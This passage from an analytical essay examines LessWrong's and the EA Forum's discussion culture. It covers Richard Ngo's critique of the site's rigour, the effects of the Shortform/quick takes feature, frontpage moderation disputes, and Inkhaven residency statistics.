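As evidence, he sorted into groups the top posts from LessWrong's review of 2018 and others that a defender of the site had linked to. Many were interesting speculation about psychology or society that he couldn't check, though he noted that one was at least based on a single study. Others explained basic ideas from other fields, such as voting theory. He thought these were useful to readers but would count as progress only if people built on them. He first wrote that he hadn't seen much of that, then corrected himself about one post that had led to a lot of further work. He thought LessWrong's early essays had drawn much more on the best academic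 work.

An obvious weakness of Ngo's sample, raised in the replies, is that the review may favour widely read, enjoyable posts over those that contribute most. But the site had chosen to honour these posts, so they are fair evidence of what its users valued.

A member of the LessWrong team agreed that the site was bad at following up on its ideas but didn't think low standards were the reason. He thought LessWrong was good at producing hypotheses but poor at connecting people who could work on them, and that it might make progress 10 to 100 times as fast with better collaboration. He also thought its standards were in some ways higher than those of science, because its users would consider subtle evidence that scientists throw out. Ngo answered that accepting more kinds of evidence is a lower standard, even if a useful one. He also doubted that poor coordination could explain the problem,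 because hundreds or thousands of people had used the site for years, and some of them would have supplied depth if they had cared about it.

They also disagreed about what the site should produce. Ngo had written that "one proven claim is worth a dozen compelling hypotheses", and that LessWrong produced almost only hypotheses. The team member replied that in some fields new ideas are the scarce thing, and that some theories need years of work before anyone can test them. Ngo accepted that "proven" was misleading and said he would take one fully worked-out theory over a dozen appealing ideas. He still doubted that anyone could work out the theories popular on LessWrong without reading the academic literature and making predictions.

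Other users conceded more. One agreed that people were forgetting that scholarship and experiments should come next, and said LessWrong needed people who would do hard and sometimes boring work, such as literature reviews. Another described the site's approach as "babble and prune", generating many ideas and then discarding the bad ones. This user wrote that it had been essential to get people generating ideas again, but that LessWrong could now set clearer expectations about the pruning. Ngo thought this model left out most of the work. He said the pruning should be followed by extensive scholarship, more pruning, and finally a summary that everyone can learn from. He thought each step was harder than the last, and that the site mainly lacked the scholarship and the summaries.

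One reason may be that research takes more time than people with other jobs can spare. A reader quoted the writer Venkatesh Rao, who had tried independent research and given it up. Rao estimated that a blog post takes at most a week, with about three hours of unseen work for every visible hour, while real research takes more than ten unseen hours for every visible one. Another commenter noted that academics put up with demanding standards because their careers depend on it, but volunteers who feel browbeaten stop posting. This commenter suggested that readers hold new ideas more provisionally and give authors a clear way to earn wider acceptance. Ngo thought this was much the same as his own proposal. He explained that he had no objection to short, speculative posts and was criticising readers who changed their minds too much because of them.

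## How the feature has affected the forum

Developers of LessWrong and the EA Forum think quick takes have been good for discussion, but neither team seems to have published counts of quick takes over time. In *Sarah Cheng's Quick takes*, Cheng, who works on the EA Forum, responded to an article about how her team runs it and called its homepage quick takes section "really successful". One of her reasons was that LessWrong had copied the section, though this shows little more than that another team liked the idea. A LessWrong developer replied that putting quick takes on the homepage had been "very good" and had led to a substantial amount of high-quality discussion that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The developer added that this was an impression from using the site and that they hadn't checked any figures.

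The figures shouldn't be hard to get, because LessWrong's database flags every quick take and Cheng's team already measures how much time people spend on some parts of its forum. In the same thread, she said her best post had received about 23 hours of attention in total, compared with very roughly 8 hours a day for the audio narration of posts. She gave no such figure for quick takes.

### Comfort with rough ideas

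Raemon had hoped Shortform would make people more comfortable posting unpolished ideas anywhere on LessWrong. In *How ForumMagnum builds communities of inquiry*, Fisher (2023) suggested that it had the opposite effect. The essay is about how users learn the norms of LessWrong and the EA Forum from the design of ForumMagnum, the software the two sites shared. For example, pressing Enter in the comment box starts a new paragraph instead of sending the comment, which encourages people to write more.

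Fisher called Shortform an example of "zoning". City planners keep pollution away from homes by giving industry its own district, and he thought LessWrong had similarly given rough writing its own section. LessWrong told users that "exploratory, draft-stage, rough, and rambly thoughts are all welcome on Shortform". He took this to imply that such thoughts weren't generally welcome elsewhere, and that a normal post should be long and carefully edited.

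He reached this conclusion by studying the interface. He had no data on what people posted before and after the 2019 launch, and nobody had checked the zoning claim. He described himself as an outsider who didn't know how the developers made their decisions. *How ForumMagnum builds communities of inquiry* recommends that the developers borrow surveys from education research to measure the quality of discussion, because none of the forums had ever checked whether users followed the intended norms.

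Raemon replied that he hadn't meant this, but he accepted that Shortform could create a vague sense that other parts of the site weren't for off-the-cuff thinking. He also said Shortform "hasn't quite worked the way I hoped", although the main problem he named was that it was too hard to find.

Fisher then accepted that the developers hadn't intended any zoning. He also discovered that he had misunderstood agreement voting, his other example of zoning. He had thought the ordinary karma vote was supposed to ignore agreement. These mistakes make the essay a poor guide to what the developers wanted, but they support its claim about the effect on users, since someone who had studied the site closely had inferred a rule that nobody intended.

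Raemon was judging the version of the feature that LessWrong kept on its own page. After quick takes moved to the homepage, one user wrote that quick takes felt "emotionally cheap", while a proper post felt official and left its author vaguely unhappy if it did badly. The user blamed much of this on the wait to find out whether moderators would put a post on the frontpage. For this user, at least, quick takes had become the comfortable place Raemon wanted, but writing posts had not become more comfortable.

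Another user wished people would publish more "discussion posts", in which someone names a topic, adds a few initial thoughts and asks what everyone else thinks. They felt that such posts would break a cultural norm, even on Shortform, though less so there. They proposed labeling them so that uninterested readers could filter them out. The user doesn't seem very inhibited in their own feed, which includes notes on toothbrushing, air purifiers and how cheap salt and spices have become. The note on salt and spices drew replies about the sewers of Pompeii and the sodium in tortilla chips.

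Some people were still reluctant to post. In a discussion of the state of the site in 2023, when Shortform was about four years old, a long-standing contributor said they used to post their weird ideas to LessWrong immediately but had stopped because they expected a discouraging reception. They thought this happens to every community as it ages and its radical ideas harden into dogma. A separate place for rough ideas can make polish less necessary, but does little to change how readers treat ideas they dislike.

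### Discussion moving out of posts

If quick takes feel easier to write than posts, people may write quick takes about things that would once have become posts. A user quoted in Lightcone's December 2025 fundraising appeal thought something like this had happened. They wrote that in September most of the interesting discussion on LessWrong was "happening inside shortforms", but that most of it had since moved back to posts, which they considered "very healthy".

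The user gave the credit to Inkhaven, a residency at Lightcone's Berkeley campus where 41 writers paid to spend November publishing a blog post every day. The user had found September's top posts uninspired and thought their authors were catering to the lowest common denominator of LessWrong readers. November's top posts covered a much wider range of topics, though the user admitted having read fewer of them.

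Lightcone Infrastructure published figures for that November, misprinting the year as 2026. Inkhaven authors wrote about 212 of the month's 748 posts. Their posts averaged 50 karma, compared with 27.8 for everyone else's, and took 11 of the top 20 places. By these figures, an Inkhaven post was about three times as likely as another post to reach the top 20 (11 of about 212, compared with 9 of the other 536), though Habryka concluded that it was about twice as likely.

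These figures cover only posts, so they don't show that discussion left quick takes. Inkhaven's writers had to publish something every day, so they would have added plenty of posts even if everyone else had kept writing quick takes as before. To test the user's claim, Lightcone would have to count the quick takes people wrote in September and November and the replies they received.

The karma comparison may make Inkhaven's writing look better than it was. If 41 people each published once a day for 30 days, they wrote about 1,230 pieces, most of which can't have appeared on LessWrong. The writers may well have chosen to post their better pieces there, or those most likely to appeal to the site's readers.

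The user may still have been right about where the interesting discussion was. But posts could have improved while quick takes stayed the same, and a reader who had been bored by September's posts would probably have noticed much the same change. Lightcone says the amount of new content submitted to LessWrong more than tripled in 2025, and that much of it broke the site's rules on AI-generated writing. A count of quick takes could also mislead, since they could have become more numerous while making up a smaller share of what people wrote.

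### News and politics on the homepage

Quick takes count as frontpage by default, which gave authors a way around the moderators. If moderators classed a political post as personal, its author could say much the same thing in a quick take and put it back in front of homepage readers.

Some time after quick takes reached the homepage in late 2023, the moderator kave announced in a quick take that the team would move more of them to personal. There had been "a rash of highly upvoted quick takes" that didn't meet the frontpage guidelines. Many were about current events, perhaps because they were political, promoted something or dealt with the community's internal affairs. kave wrote that all of these were fine or even good things to write on LessWrong, but that the moderators wanted the frontpage to stay "timeless".

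Another member of the team explained that web forums tend to slide towards news and arguments about themselves, which make a bad first impression. These topics fail to attract many good potential users, and newcomers who do stay learn that this is what people on LessWrong normally talk about. A third person worried less about the guidelines themselves than about people dodging them to promote something.

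The main objection was that the setting that shows personal posts on the homepage didn't cover quick takes, so when moderators removed one from the homepage, even readers who wanted to see it there couldn't. A reader asked the team to stop removing quick takes until the setting covered them. The moderator doing the removals declined but promised to keep track of the problem. The moderator also said that every quick take removed that day had followed a post on the same topic, and that moderators had already made most or all of those posts personal. The reader was much less bothered if the policy was only meant to stop people from using quick takes to get around that decision. This evidence covers one day and comes from the person making the decisions, but it suggests that some people were using the loophole.

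One user responded that they would now have to write their less suitable quick takes as posts. This was sensible, because personal posts had become easier to see than personal quick takes, but it was awkward for a feature meant to spare people from writing posts. The same user had believed that quick takes were for things "not good enough for a post", and somebody replied, "Not good enough for a post, good enough for front page, apparently."

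Others were confused about the standards themselves. One had been reading LessWrong since 2012 and still didn't know what a post had to do to meet them. The team hadn't always been clear about them either. On another occasion, a moderator moved a divisive post to personal and explained that the team was still debating the rule. The site's guidance told authors to avoid political topics, while Habryka and Ruby had come to care more about whether a piece would be worth reading later, a test that some political writing could pass.

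The team also tried to shorten the wait for a frontpage decision, which made posts feel official. A moderator trained a simple statistical model to predict whether each new post would reach the frontpage, and planned to let it decide immediately, with moderators reviewing its choices afterwards. When a user complained that nobody could see an automatic system's criteria, the reply was that people still reviewed every decision, so the criteria were no more obscure than before.

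A strict rule against timely material would probably have excluded some of the most consequential quick takes, the ones about non-disparagement agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic. They covered current events at two companies where many LessWrong users had friends or colleagues. A commenter on Cheng's quick take worried that LessWrong's quick takes were heavy on "social drama" because such topics had almost no other outlet on the homepage. But the commenter also thought it was partly a success that the community could discuss these topics somewhere without letting them take over the whole site.

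The EA Forum has had a similar dispute over its "Community" label, which is for posts about the effective altruism movement itself. In *Jan Kulveit's Quick takes*, Kulveit objected to the label on one of his posts, which he said was about ideas, and suspected that moderators used it for subjects they wanted people to think less about. He moved the post to LessWrong and left a quick take in its place. The EA Forum team apologised for the frustration and said it had fewer staff and moderators than the year before.

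### Rigour and findability

Ruby had worried that LessWrong's new feed would favour short items over long ones. A meme in Ruby's quick takes contained a related complaint, that LessWrong was "teetering on the edge of epistemic rigor" and that shortform was to blame. One user replied that this was a misunderstanding of the problem. They agreed that LessWrong wasn't rigorous enough to produce important and correct insights consistently, and thought it had mostly stopped trying, but they considered the effect of shortform "negligible at best".

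This user gave two other reasons. One was that people didn't follow basic standards of argument, and some wouldn't even give an example of what they meant by a word when asked. The other was the shortage of scholarship, and of summaries distilled from it, that Ngo had pointed out. The user thought most people found writing either too slow and not enough fun, and that an online forum gives them little reason to do it. The user therefore believed that making everyone pad their shortforms with a few more paragraphs would achieve nothing. In the user's view, LessWrong needed far more detailed analyses like those of Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, and such posts got less attention and praise than they deserved.

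A second user asked why authors had to do the scholarship themselves when they could ask a forum of experts what was wrong with an idea. The first replied that no such forum existed for the questions LessWrong users care about, because experts can't point to literature that settles them. Doing the work properly would take something like a full-time job, without an academic's pay or publications. The second user only wanted to stop people from "reinventing the wheel and making it square", and listed philosophy and physics forums that might help. Asking there seems a reasonable way to catch known errors, but somebody on LessWrong would still have to write the distillation.

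The dates support the first user's view of Shortform. Much of Ngo's evidence came from posts written in 2018, the year before Shortform launched, so the feature didn't cause whatever was wrong with them. The feature could have made things worse since then, particularly after it moved to the homepage, but nobody in the thread offered evidence that it had.

Quick takes are more likely to do harm by making good work hard to find. The user who called them emotionally cheap also complained that "a ton of the best content ends up there", where it has no titles or tags and is harder to search. If that is right, the format adds to the shortage of distillation, because people can't summarise or build on ideas they don't know exist. In the 2023 discussion, several users also said they had filtered out posts tagged as AI, which they couldn't do with quick takes.

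Timing makes the problem worse. Another participant in that discussion said comments on a new post usually got a response, while comments on anything more than two weeks old often got none, so writing them felt like wasted effort. A third participant often found outside writing worth sharing but thought it would be "drowned out" in a shortform.

Users have suggested ways to keep the best quick takes from being lost, such as a reaction button meaning "I wish this were a post", or an equally informal format with more of a post's features. Some authors preserve their own quick takes, as Tan did when he added titles to those he republished.
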